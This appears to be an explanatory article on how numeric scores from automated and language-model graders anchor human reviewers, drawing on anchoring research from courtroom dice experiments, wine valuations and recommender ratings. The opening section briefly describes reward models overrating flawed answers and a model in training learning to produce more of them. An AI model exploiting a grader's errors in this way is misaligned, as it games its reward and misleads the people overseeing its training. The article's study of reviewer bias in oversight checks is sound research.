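# Anchoring of human reviewers on numeric scores shown by automated graders

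## What it means for a shown score to anchor a reviewer, and how the pull is measured

A language-model grader gives an AI system's answer 8 out of 10. A reviewer sees that score and gives the answer 6. She would have given it 4 if she had not seen the grader's score. This effect is called anchoring, which means that a person's numeric judgment moves toward a number they considered beforehand. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly with trivia questions and prices, and more recently with people who see a machine's estimate while rating something.

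An automated grader is a program that gives a piece of work a score or verdict. A language-model grader uses a language model to do this, often with instructions on what a good answer looks like. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The model in training writes many answers, the grader scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader overrates some kind of bad answer, the model learns to write more answers of that kind.

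In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for written rubrics that reproduced the choices of graders OpenAI had trained on human preferences. One grader, trained to compare web pages, preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons did not work. Another, trained on the preferences of ordinary users, put usable content such as code and lists ahead of accuracy. Nobody can see these errors from the scores alone, so developers can also have people rate a sample of graded answers. This spot check is meant to find out how often the grader is wrong, and whoever designs it has to decide whether the reviewers see the grader's score while they rate.

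### Anchoring, automation bias and taking advice

Chapman and Johnson (2000) point out in *Incorporating the Irrelevant* that researchers have used "anchoring" to mean a procedure (showing people a number before they judge), its result (their judgments shift) and a supposed mental process behind that result. Chapman and Johnson use the word only for the result, and they count a judgment as anchored when it ends up "too close to the anchor". That wording suits experiments with irrelevant numbers, but a grader's score usually carries some information, so it is better to use "anchoring" for the shift alone and to ask separately whether the shift was a mistake.

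Automation bias overlaps with anchoring but is a different idea. It means accepting a wrong output because it came from a machine, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists working with an AI system, counts a case of automation bias when someone gives up a correct judgment to follow the machine's wrong advice. Whether a change counts therefore depends on the right answer. If the answer in the spot check deserves a 4, the reviewer was right until she saw the grader's score, and her move is both anchoring and automation bias. If it deserves a 7, the same two-point move brought her closer to the right score, so it is anchoring but not automation bias. Automation bias can also occur without a number. For example, a reviewer who trusts the grader may not look up an invented citation that it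 failed to flag.

A reviewer who moves her score toward a good grader's may be taking advice, as she would from a colleague. Distinguishing sensible use of advice from bias requires knowing how far she moved her score and how far she should have moved it.

### Two ways to measure the pull

The anchoring index compares two groups of people who judge the same thing after seeing different numbers:

anchoring index = (average judgment after the high anchor − average judgment after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

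Suppose reviewers are randomly split into two groups that rate the same answer. One group sees a score of 8 beside it and gives an average rating of 6.2. The other sees a score of 3 and gives an average rating of 4.2. The index is (6.2 − 4.2) / (8 − 3) = 0.4. An index of 0 would mean that the score shown made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the groups' average ratings differed by as much as the scores they saw.

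Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment in which Kahneman and Knetsch asked people in Toronto whether they would pay $25, or $200, to clean up certain lakes, and then asked them what the average resident would contribute. The mean answers were $14 and $36, which gives an anchoring index of 22/175, or about 0.13. Other participants estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and their answers, 24% and 29%, showed no anchoring effect. Anchoring is strongest when the number shown could be the answer, because it is on the same scale and about the same quantity. A score out of ten shown next to an empty box for a rating out of ten meets both conditions.

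Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They first had a calibration group estimate uncertain quantities with no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people. With a calibration group, a researcher can convert each anchored estimate into a percentile and pool results from quite different questions. The method requires two anchors for the same item, and because it describes a group, a researcher cannot use it to determine how far any one reviewer moved.

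For one reviewer the usual measure is the weight of advice, w:

w = (final rating − independent rating) / (displayed score − independent rating)

In the spot check, w is (6 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.5, because the reviewer moved half the distance from her own rating to the grader's score. If she had stayed at 4, w would be 0, and if she had moved to 8, it would be 1. This measure requires only one displayed score, but the researcher must know the reviewer's independent rating, which usually means asking for it before showing the score.

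The two measures are equal if every reviewer's final rating is (1 − w) times her independent rating plus w times the displayed score, with the same w in every case. Subtracting the low group's average from the high group's then cancels the independent ratings and leaves w times the gap between the anchors, so the index equals w. The equality fails if people discount a score that is far from their own view, or if having already written down a rating makes them reluctant to change it.

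The weight of advice is also undefined or unstable in some ordinary cases. When the independent rating equals the displayed score, the formula divides by zero, so every case in which the reviewer and grader agreed from the start is excluded. When the two differ by one point, a small change in the final rating changes w a lot. A reviewer who first said 7 and then saw an 8 has a w of 2 if she settles on 9 and −1 if she settles on 6. If the rating form accepts only whole numbers, she cannot record a w of 0.5. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can pull the average toward the middle and hide the size of the effect.

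They also discuss a variant that always lies between 0 and 1 when it can be computed. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice, ignoring signs. However, it doesn't show which direction the person moved. The reviewer who went from 7 down to 6 after seeing an 8 gets 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, the same value she would get for moving a third of the way up to the 8.

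### How far a reviewer should move

As a benchmark, Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that a weight of about 50% is rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. That weight is right only if the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate. People typically give advice less weight, around 30% in one well-known study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system gave its advice an average weight of about 54%.

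The general rule takes a few lines. Let the reviewer's independent rating be the true quality plus an error with variance R, and let the grader's score be the true quality plus an error with variance G. (Variance is the average squared error when the errors average out to zero.) Assume that both sets of errors do average out to zero and that they are unrelated. If the reviewer puts weight w on the grader's score, the variance of her final error is

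(1 − w)² × R + w² × G

and this is smallest when

w = R / (R + G).

The best weight to give the grader's score is the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of the reviewer's and the grader's error variances. The weight is therefore larger for a reviewer who is often far off, and small for a good reviewer with a poor grader.

If a reviewer typically misses by two points (R = 4) and the grader by one (G = 1), the best weight on the grader's score is 4/5, so she should move from 4 to 7.2. Stopping at 6 uses the grader too little but still cuts her error variance from 4 to 1.25, compared with 0.8 at the best weight. If she instead misses by one point and the grader by two, the best weight is 0.2 and the best final rating is 4.8. The same move from 4 to 6 then makes her less accurate, raising her error variance from 1 to 1.25.

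Neither assumption is safe with language-model graders. If the grader is consistently too generous by b points and the reviewer does not correct for it, b² is added to G in the denominator. With the accurate grader of the first example, a generosity of two points cuts the best weight from 0.8 to 4/9, about 0.44. Errors may also be correlated, because graders trained on human preferences can pick up weaknesses that a reviewer may share, such as a liking for confident answers. Such correlation shifts the best weight toward the more accurate judge and reduces the benefit of combining the two. With variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, no blend does better than the more accurate judge alone.

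In practice, a reviewer needs to know G to decide how much weight to give the shown score, but G is roughly what the spot check is supposed to find out. Even a perfectly weighted rating compromises the check, because it already contains part of the score being tested.

This is why psychologists who want to demonstrate a bias prefer arbitrary anchors. Some movement toward a fairly accurate grader's score is correct, so an experimenter who sees a w of 0.5 cannot call it an error without knowing both variances. If the anchor is a die roll, the best weight is zero and any movement toward it is a mistake. Chapman and Johnson add that participants may reasonably assume an experimenter would not mention a number unless it mattered, but not when the number is obviously irrelevant. They describe an experiment in which people estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat after considering a number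 made from their own phone numbers. Arbitrary anchors also make the bias harder to demonstrate. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that anchoring effects were large on average but reduced or absent when the anchor was random.

### Why the rating moves

A reviewer could also lean toward the score without weighing it as advice, and psychologists disagree about why. The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. The reviewer starts from the 8, finds it too high for what she has read, tries 7, then 6, and stops at the first rating that seems plausible. If she finds anything from 4 to 6 plausible, she stops at 6, but she would have stopped at 4 if she had started from 2. If this explanation is right, the pull should be strongest for answers that are hard to judge, because the plausible range is wide, and for reviewers who are tired or hurried.

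*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) made the idea testable by assuming that people move away from the anchor in equal steps, pausing after each, until they stop. A time limit that cuts this short should leave them closer to the anchor. For example, a reviewer who starts at 8 and moves one point every five seconds would reach 6 in ten seconds but only 7 in five. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, time limits did not make anchoring stronger.

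The two studies with ordinary typed answers are the most informative. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or half the true value. The high hints produced estimates about 1,570 km longer than the low ones, a very large effect, and a two-minute time limit made only a small difference that was not statistically significant. In the other, 368 people answered standard trivia questions after seeing an example answer attributed to another participant, which is closer to seeing a grader's score. A time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2 but left the anchoring effect about the same.

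The remaining two studies mainly show how much anchoring depends on the format. When people marked distances between cities on a line that also showed the anchor, their answers moved away from it. Estimates were about 56 km lower when the anchor was 100 km higher. When people had to choose between two given answers, the experimenters detected no anchoring, though only 60 of a planned 100 people took part. Neither study found the usual pull toward the anchor, so they provide little evidence about whether time weakens it.

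So the case against step-by-step adjustment in one direction is decent but indirect. The experimenters varied the time people had but did not observe the steps, and hurried people may have taken the same steps faster. Röseler and colleagues want to drop the current model, but they still regard adjustment as the most promising idea and suggest that people may overshoot and come back. Other evidence is mixed. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that mental load increased anchoring, as expected if people adjust. But Chapman and Johnson found little sign that paying people for accuracy helps, which is hard to explain if people anchor because they stop adjusting too early. And Epley and Gilovich, in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), argued that people adjust from numbers they think of themselves and know to be wrong, but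 not from uncertain numbers that someone else supplies, such as a grader's score.

In selective recall, which the psychological literature calls "selective accessibility", the shown score biases how the reviewer reads the answer, before she chooses her own score. When she sees the 8, she asks whether the answer deserves it and looks for reasons why it might. She notices the clear structure and passes over the gap in the argument, which she would have noticed had she seen a 3. She could defend her 6 with evidence that she sincerely thinks is representative. More time may not help her if she spends it on the same one-sided search.

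In an experiment that looks much like this, Chapman and Johnson had people evaluate apartments after considering a high or low number. Those given the high number spent more time looking at the good features, and those given the low number spent more on the bad ones. Asking people for a reason against the anchor reduced its effect, whereas asking for a reason in its favour did not change it, presumably because they had already thought of some. But later replications have counted against the theory, and Röseler and colleagues describe it as falsified.

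Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, use eye-tracking to defend both accounts. When an anchor was present, their participants spent about a fifth less time looking at the relevant material, such as consumer reviews of a product whose price they had to estimate. They take this as a sign of selective search. It seems just as likely that people read less because they already had a number to work from, since looking time does not show which evidence they skipped. Their evidence for adjustment is that estimates were further from anchors that were further from the truth, but that would happen under almost any account in which the anchor pulls estimates only part of the way. The reduced reading is a concern for a spot check whatever its cause.

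According to the scale-distortion account, a shown score changes how the reviewer uses the scale, not her opinion of the answer. Next to an 8, a 4 looks lower than the impression she wants to convey, so she writes 6 for an answer she would otherwise have given a 4. Her written comments should then be the same with or without the score, and the pull should fade once she has used other numbers on the same scale. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) tested whether the pull fades by putting twelve other questions on that scale between the anchor and the estimate, and the anchor still influenced the estimate. A fixed scale such as 1 to 10 may not offer much protection either. A meta-analysis of legal judgments, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased*, found no smaller effects when people answered on a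 bounded scale, and its authors counted this as evidence against scale distortion.

A newer explanation resembles the adjustment account but doesn't assume that the reviewer stops searching for the right score too early. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes part of the effect to a dislike of adjustments that feel extreme. A reviewer might be fairly sure that an answer deserves a 4 but hesitate to write that beside an 8 because a four-point correction looks drastic. In that case, she may have judged the answer well, and her comments could be a better guide to its quality than her score.

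## Numbers that people know to be random: the dice experiments

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. In front of participants, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, which gives an anchoring index of 20/55, or about 0.36. If the participants believed the spin was random, the whole shift was a mistake.

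### Lawyers with loaded dice

The participants had no stake in the answer and probably little idea what it was. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in court, argues that the finding would matter much more if experienced judges also moved their sentences toward random numbers. She had tested this with Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. Their paper, *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), reports four studies of German legal professionals, with a few dozen participants each.

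In the first study, a journalist asked some lawyers whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same question about three years. The lawyers who heard the higher number gave longer sentences. A journalist who has followed a case might have a sensible idea of how it will end, despite having no say in sentencing, so the number wasn't clearly worthless.

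The participants in the second study were judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience, whom the experimenters recruited at a conference. They read a file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. The prosecutor then demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions explained that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then gave their own sentence. According to *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, a summary of the research by the consultancy The Decision Lab, the average sentence was about four months after the low demand and six after the high one. That gives an index of about 2/6, or 0.33.

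Some of these judges may not have believed the instructions, so participants in the third study generated the number themselves by throwing a pair of dice. The experimenters had loaded the dice to give a total of three or nine. Participants wrote the total into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand and then sentenced the same shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months after a three and eight months after a nine, which gives an index of about 0.5. Because these averages are rounded to whole months, the exact index could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

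When the experimenters asked afterwards, 79% of the participants said the dice roll was irrelevant to their decision. If nobody went further than the number rolled, the other 21% can't have produced the whole effect, because the index would have been only 0.21 even if they had all copied the number exactly and everyone else had ignored it. Englich suspects that some of the 21% had noticed the number's effect on them and were admitting it, since they were asked after they had chosen the sentence.

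Popular accounts usually merge the second and third studies. Daniel Kahneman later wrote that German judges with an average of more than fifteen years on the bench rolled the dice. But Englich describes the people who rolled the dice as junior lawyers who had recently begun to work on criminal cases. The experienced judges and prosecutors only read that their number was random. Neither study tested experienced judges who had rolled the dice themselves and so were certain that the number meant nothing.

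The fourth study tested for a mechanism. Participants again threw dice and compared the result with the right sentence, but before sentencing they had to sort words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory, as quickly as possible. They sorted the incriminating words faster after a high roll than after a low one. The selective-recall account predicts this, because someone who has just considered nine months should have the reasons for a harsh sentence fresh in mind. But quick sorting doesn't show that those reasons lengthened the sentence. Mussweiler and Englich had reported a related finding, that numbers flashed too briefly to notice shifted people's estimates and sped up their recognition of matching words. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that two close, preregistered attempts to repeat that result failed. The fourth study is therefore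 weak support for a theory that was already in doubt.

### Does experience protect a judge?

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* reports that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. A later experiment, in *Moody experts* (Englich and Soder, 2009), allows a closer comparison because it used a similar shoplifting case and the same demands of three and nine months. Englich and Soder recruited 163 junior lawyers and students of other subjects and put them in a happy or sad mood by having them describe an event from their own lives. This time the prosecutor in the case made the demand, with no suggestion that it was random, and the defence always asked for one month.

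| Participants | Source of the number | Average after 3 months | Average after 9 months | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and prosecutors (*Playing dice with criminal sentences*) | Prosecutor, described as random | about 4 | about 6 | about 0.33 |
| Junior lawyers (*Playing dice with criminal sentences*) | Own dice roll | about 5 | about 8 | about 0.5 |
| Junior lawyers, sad (Englich and Soder) | Prosecutor | 4.85 | 7.44 | 0.43 |
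| Junior lawyers, happy (Englich and Soder) | Prosecutor | 5.42 | 8.60 | 0.53 |
| Other students, sad (Englich and Soder) | Prosecutor | 3.07 | 6.19 | 0.52 |
| Other students, happy (Englich and Soder) | Prosecutor | 5.02 | 5.28 | 0.04 |

The junior lawyers moved about as far toward a prosecutor's demand as toward a dice roll. If they were weighing the number as advice, the prosecutor's demand should have moved them more, since a dice roll carries no information about the right sentence. Either the source hardly matters once a lawyer has compared the number with her own idea of the sentence, or the lawyers in the dice experiment did not treat their number as meaningless. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the defence's demand and the mood exercise, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

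Legal training did not protect against the anchor in this experiment. Only the happy students resisted it, and with about twenty people in each group, that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The lawyers felt more certain of their sentences than the students did, with average ratings of 6.4 and 4.8 out of 9. In another experiment that Englich describes, judges' certainty was unrelated to how far the anchor moved them.

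*50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint that combines a meta-analysis with the experiment on 1,968 people described earlier, however, found weaker anchoring among people who knew more about the subject, in both the pooled studies and the experiment. The two findings may be compatible. Someone who knows roughly how long the Elbe is will consider only a narrow range of answers, but experience of sentencing may not narrow the range much. When experienced judges read the same shoplifting file with no anchor, their decisions ranged from acquittal to fifteen months, so both three and nine months were well within the range that trained people found acceptable. Expertise might likewise protect a human reviewer from anchoring only on items where experts agree.

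### Judges and numbers that might mean something

American judges have taken part in several anchoring experiments, though none used dice. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) describe some of their earlier ones in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* In one, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half first had to rule on a frivolous motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all of them denied the motion, but the group's average award was $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the judges who had not seen it. If the second figure is taken as the independent judgment, the motion moved the average award about 31% of the way to $75,000.

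In another experiment, administrative law judges set damages for mental anguish in a discrimination case. All of them read that the plaintiff had seen a similar person win money on a court television show, but only some were told the amount, $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without the figure and $50,000 with it. This is an eightfold increase, but it covers only about 11% of the distance from $6,250 to $415,300. The effect looks enormous as a ratio but modest as a share of that distance, so the choice of measure matters when comparing studies of money with studies of ratings on a ten-point scale.

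Numbers that the judges were legally required to disregard also influenced their awards. They awarded less when they learned that the plaintiff in the injury case had been willing to settle for $175,000, and more when they learned that the plaintiff wanted at least $10 million. The materials included a reminder that evidence rules barred the use of settlement talks.

Rachlinski and colleagues concede that these numbers arguably carried information, since a low settlement offer may well suggest a weak case. The German dice experiment was the only direct evidence they knew of that obviously irrelevant numbers affect judges, and they had doubts about it. Throwing dice before sentencing someone is so strange that the participants may not have taken the exercise seriously, in which case they had little reason to resist the number they rolled. It is also hard to guess what they thought the dice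 were for.

The courtroom experiments also provide evidence on whether a second person can correct for an anchor. Englich reports that defence lawyers who read a demand for 34 months recommended longer sentences for their client than those who read a demand for 12 months, although none said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. The experimenters then gave each lawyer's recommendation to a judge along with the prosecutor's demand, and most of the prosecutor's influence on the judges came through the defence's recommendations. Englich suggested letting the defence speak first. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, tested the order of the speeches in a preregistered experiment with 475 law students and a manslaughter case. Both sides' demands influenced the sentence, but the order made no difference.

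Imhoff and Nickolaus also noticed that the earlier German studies asked participants whether the demand was too high or too low before asking for a sentence. That question might produce some of the effect by itself, because a lawyer who has just called nine months "just right" would look inconsistent if she then wrote four. In one of those studies, the effect disappeared when the experimenters left the question out. Imhoff and Nickolaus did not ask it and still found that the demands mattered, but their demands came from lawyers who had argued the case. It is unknown whether a dice roll would move a lawyer who was never asked to judge it. A spot-check form repeats the German procedure if it asks "Do you agree with the grader's score?" before asking for a rating, but not if it only displays the score.

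### A ten-sided die and a bottle of wine

The strongest evidence against the dice study comes from an Amsterdam laboratory experiment, reported in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020). In it, 316 people, mostly economics students, each rolled a ten-sided die twice while an experimenter watched. The first roll gave the euros of a price and the second gave the tenths, so a six and a four made €6.40. Participants then said whether they would sell a bottle of wine the experimenters had given them for the price they had rolled.

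Next they stated the lowest price they would accept for the bottle. The computer draws a buying price at random, and anyone whose minimum is no higher sells at that price. This procedure rewards an honest answer, because a minimum above one's true value risks missing a good sale and one below it risks a bad sale. Participants knew that one of their five decisions in the session would count for real.

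The half of the participants with the higher rolls set an average minimum price of €6.07, and the half with the lower rolls €5.79, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the anchor varies continuously, as it did here, the slope of a line fitted to the data serves as the anchoring index. Each extra euro on the dice went with about two extra cents on the minimum price (slope 0.019, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). An index like the wheel's 0.36 or the dice study's 0.5 is far outside that interval, but a small effect, such as the 0.13 from the Toronto question about cleaning up lakes, is just inside it.

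Ioannidis and colleagues had preregistered their tests and estimated that they had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had planned for. The result held when they excluded the 51 people whose two answers contradicted each other, and it was the same for economists and non-economists, and for men and women. The result contrasts with that of an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who used the last digits of participants' social security numbers. Participants whose digits were in the top fifth valued various goods at two to three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. In the Amsterdam experiment, the same ratio was 1.07.

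Ioannidis and colleagues favour the explanation that people in the earlier experiments did not see the number as random. In one experiment by Chapman and Johnson, about a third of participants said they had thought their social security digits were informative. To test the idea, Ioannidis and colleagues pooled paid experiments on anchoring and prices. Anchors that were informative, or that people could have taken as informative, had a sizeable effect, whereas anchors that people clearly knew to be random had none. However, the results for clearly random anchors number only five and come from two papers, one of which is their own.

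If people follow only numbers they believe to be informative, giving them more detail about how a number was produced should weaken anchoring. Ioannidis tested this online in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) by varying how much participants learned about the process behind the number. Contrary to his prediction, more information made anchoring stronger. Perhaps a longer explanation makes people pay more attention to the number or suspect that it matters. In either case, telling people that a number is arbitrary could strengthen anchoring, and this account needs more support than it has.

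### What the pooled results can and cannot measure

The largest summary is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten. Of its 2,601 results, 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884, and it stayed large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

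Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group), with a small correction for small samples. A g of 0.825 means that the averages after high and low anchors were a little over 0.8 standard deviations apart. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the high anchor gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen person who saw the low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no anchoring.

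It is tempting to read 0.825 as a weight of advice and conclude that people move more than four fifths of the way to the anchor. That would be wrong, because g divides the shift by the spread of people's answers, not by the gap between the anchors. To convert g into an anchoring index, one needs both quantities:

anchoring index = g × standard deviation of answers / (high anchor − low anchor)

Englich and Soder's sad junior lawyers show the difference between g and the index. Their average sentences were 2.59 months apart and the standard deviation within each group was about 2.66 months, so g was a little under 1. The anchors were six months apart, which makes the index 0.43. If the prosecutor's demands had been three and fifteen months and the lawyers had given the same sentences, g would not have changed, but the index would have halved to 0.22. A large g can also arise simply because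 people without an anchor agree closely, so that even a small shift stands out.

The average also covers very different results. About 94% of the variation among the results of the high and low comparisons reflects real differences between studies, not chance. Effects were smaller or absent for random numbers, for anchors from a different dimension (such as a height before a question about width), and for anchors that people saw without comparing them to anything. They were also smaller when people earned money for accuracy or had help in resisting the anchor. But these are comparisons between studies that may differ in many other ways. The 1,968-person experiment in *50 Years of Anchoring* varied several of these conditions directly. Help in resisting the anchor and a change of dimension again reduced the effect, but payment did not. The preprint does not list random numbers among the conditions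 that the experiment confirmed.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 93 results from 29 studies of court decisions with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in studies that compared different anchors. The second figure should be larger, because a high and a low anchor pull in opposite directions. Bystranowski and colleagues also found some signs of publication bias, and preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor change the size of the effect.

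These averages are weak evidence about the effect of dice rolls, because Bystranowski and colleagues count an anchor as irrelevant if it comes from an unrelated case or if the law forbids its use, and a judge may still think such a number is informative. For example, the settlement offers in the American experiments were inadmissible, but they were not random.

### How much of the claim survives

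The wine experiment's larger sample makes its result more precise, but sample size can't explain the whole difference between the two experiments. Suppose the dice study had 25 lawyers in each group and their sentences varied about as much as those in Englich and Soder's experiment. The margin of error on its index would be about 0.25, so an index of 0.5 would have an interval from 0.25 to 0.75. The lower end is well above 0.14, the upper end of the interval for wine. Selective publication could explain some of that gap, because small experiments reach statistical significance only when they find a large effect, and the estimates from those that do tend to be too high. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack worked before preregistration was common in psychology, so readers can't check which analyses they had planned.

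Participants' beliefs differed less clearly between the two experiments than Ioannidis and colleagues' explanation requires. In both, people rolled the number themselves and had to respond to it before giving their own. The German procedure did give the number a more official role, since participants wrote it down as the prosecutor's demand, which they would be expected to take seriously in a real trial. That may have been enough to make some of them treat it as an argument.

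The task probably matters more. Most adults have bought wine and have a rough idea of what they would sell a bottle for, and the Amsterdam participants could lose money by answering carelessly. The lawyers in the German study had no market price to guide them in sentencing someone for a twelfth theft, and they lost nothing if they were wrong. The Amsterdam result may therefore not apply to judgments with a wide range of acceptable answers. However, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues ran one of the few other experiments with clearly random numbers, in which 108 people priced something unfamiliar, and they found no anchoring either.

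A direct replication of the dice study, with lawyers, loaded dice and a large preregistered sample, would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one. Other anchoring results have replicated well, sometimes with larger effects than in the original studies, but most of those replications used numbers that an experimenter supplied and never described as random.

The evidence that numbers known to be arbitrary pull experts consists of two small experiments by one group. They agree with each other, but a much larger experiment on a different task is evidence against them. A modest pull on lawyers is still plausible, particularly where the law leaves them a wide choice. An index of 0.5 is probably too high, and the experiments don't justify assuming it for other kinds of expert judgment. The evidence is much better that experts move toward numbers that might mean something, even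 when told to ignore them. A grader's score is such a number, so the judges who could not ignore a settlement offer are a closer guide to a reviewer's behaviour than the lawyers in the dice experiments.

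## Film and joke ratings made next to a predicted rating

Websites that recommend films or songs show people numbers much like an automated grader's score. A recommender system compares a person's past ratings with other people's to predict how many stars she would give something new. Many sites display the prediction and later ask her to rate the item on the same scale. Researchers can secretly alter the prediction and measure how much her rating changes with it.

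In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) had users rate films next to a predicted rating on MovieLens, a film recommendation site built by their group at the University of Minnesota. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) describes the main experiment, in which users re-rated films. When they saw no prediction, they largely repeated their old ratings. When they saw a prediction that was actually their old rating plus or minus one point, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a reposted press release, some users switched from a negative rating to a positive one, or the reverse. In a second experiment, users' ratings of films they had not rated before also moved toward skewed predictions.

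Users sensed in general that something was wrong, and they were dissatisfied with the system when its predictions were inaccurate. The researchers concluded that a dishonest system gains influence at first but loses trust over time. However, it is easier to be dissatisfied with a system than to spot which of its predictions are false, and the users' dissatisfaction did not stop the predictions from shifting their ratings.

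Memory complicates the re-rating experiment. Someone who saw a film two years ago may not be sure how much she liked it and could reasonably treat the prediction as a reminder. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore asked people to rate something immediately after watching or reading it for the first time.

### Rating a show that has just ended

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, a journal paper published in 2013, reports three laboratory experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps. Most of them read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The experimenters had made these numbers up and assigned them at random. Some participants read the number before the episode and some after it, and a control group saw no number.

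The control group's average rating was 3.22. Among people who saw the predicted rating before watching, the average was 2.78 with the low prediction and 3.48 with the high one, which gives an anchoring index of 0.70/3, or 0.23. The index was 0.18 among those who saw the prediction after watching, and the difference between the two indices was well within chance. So a prediction can influence people's ratings even when they see it only after watching the show. They might still search their memory of the episode for scenes that fit the prediction.

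Adomavicius and colleagues report that the low prediction had the stronger effect, since only the low group differed significantly from the control group. But the low prediction (1.5) was also further from the control group's mean of 3.22 than the high prediction (4.5) was. The low group's mean moved about 26% of the way to the prediction shown and the high group's about 20%, so the difference is small once distance is taken into account.

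Some of the people who saw the predicted rating beforehand also read that the system was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative. Their ratings averaged 2.83 after a low prediction and 3.08 after a high one, an anchoring index of only 0.08, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable a system seems, as they would when taking advice.

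That conclusion is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than the researchers suggest. They give the effect under the warning as 0.16 standard deviations, whereas the averages they report imply about 0.27. More importantly, they compared each effect with zero instead of comparing the two effects with each other. With about 30 people per group, a gap at least as large as the one between the indexes of 0.23 and 0.08 would arise by chance roughly one time in five, so the warning may have removed most of the effect or very little of it.

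### The change in rating per point of prediction

The second experiment used a working recommender system. Each of 197 participants rated shows they knew, and the system then picked one they had not seen, for which it predicted a rating between 2.5 and 3.5. Participants saw the true prediction, a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. Because participants watched different shows, the experimenters analysed "rating drift", the participant's rating minus the system's true prediction. The average drift was 0.40 with the raised prediction and −0.12 with the lowered one. It was about the same with the true prediction (0.13) as with none (0.14).

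In the third experiment, 61 people first rated 50 jokes with no predictions and then 40 more with a prediction beside each. The experimenters left ten of these predictions unchanged and raised or lowered the other thirty by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points. Drift rose fairly steadily, from −0.53 at the largest downward shift to 0.53 at the largest upward shift. On average, each point added to the prediction added 0.35 points to the rating.

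This slope estimates the weight of advice, w, without requiring an independent rating of the same joke. If people give the displayed prediction a weight of w and their own view a weight of 1 − w, adding one point to the shift adds w points to the rating. The experimenters chose the shifts at random, within the limits of the scale, so the shifts are not systematically related to how funny a person would have found the jokes. Differences in taste therefore add noise to the slope but do not bias it.

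| What people rated | Prediction shown | Difference in average rating, high minus low | Pull per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy episode | Invented, before viewing | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Comedy episode | Invented, after viewing | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Comedy episode | Invented, with a warning about the system | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various television shows | Real, shifted by 1.5 points | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | Real, shifted by 1.5 points | 1.06 | 0.35 |

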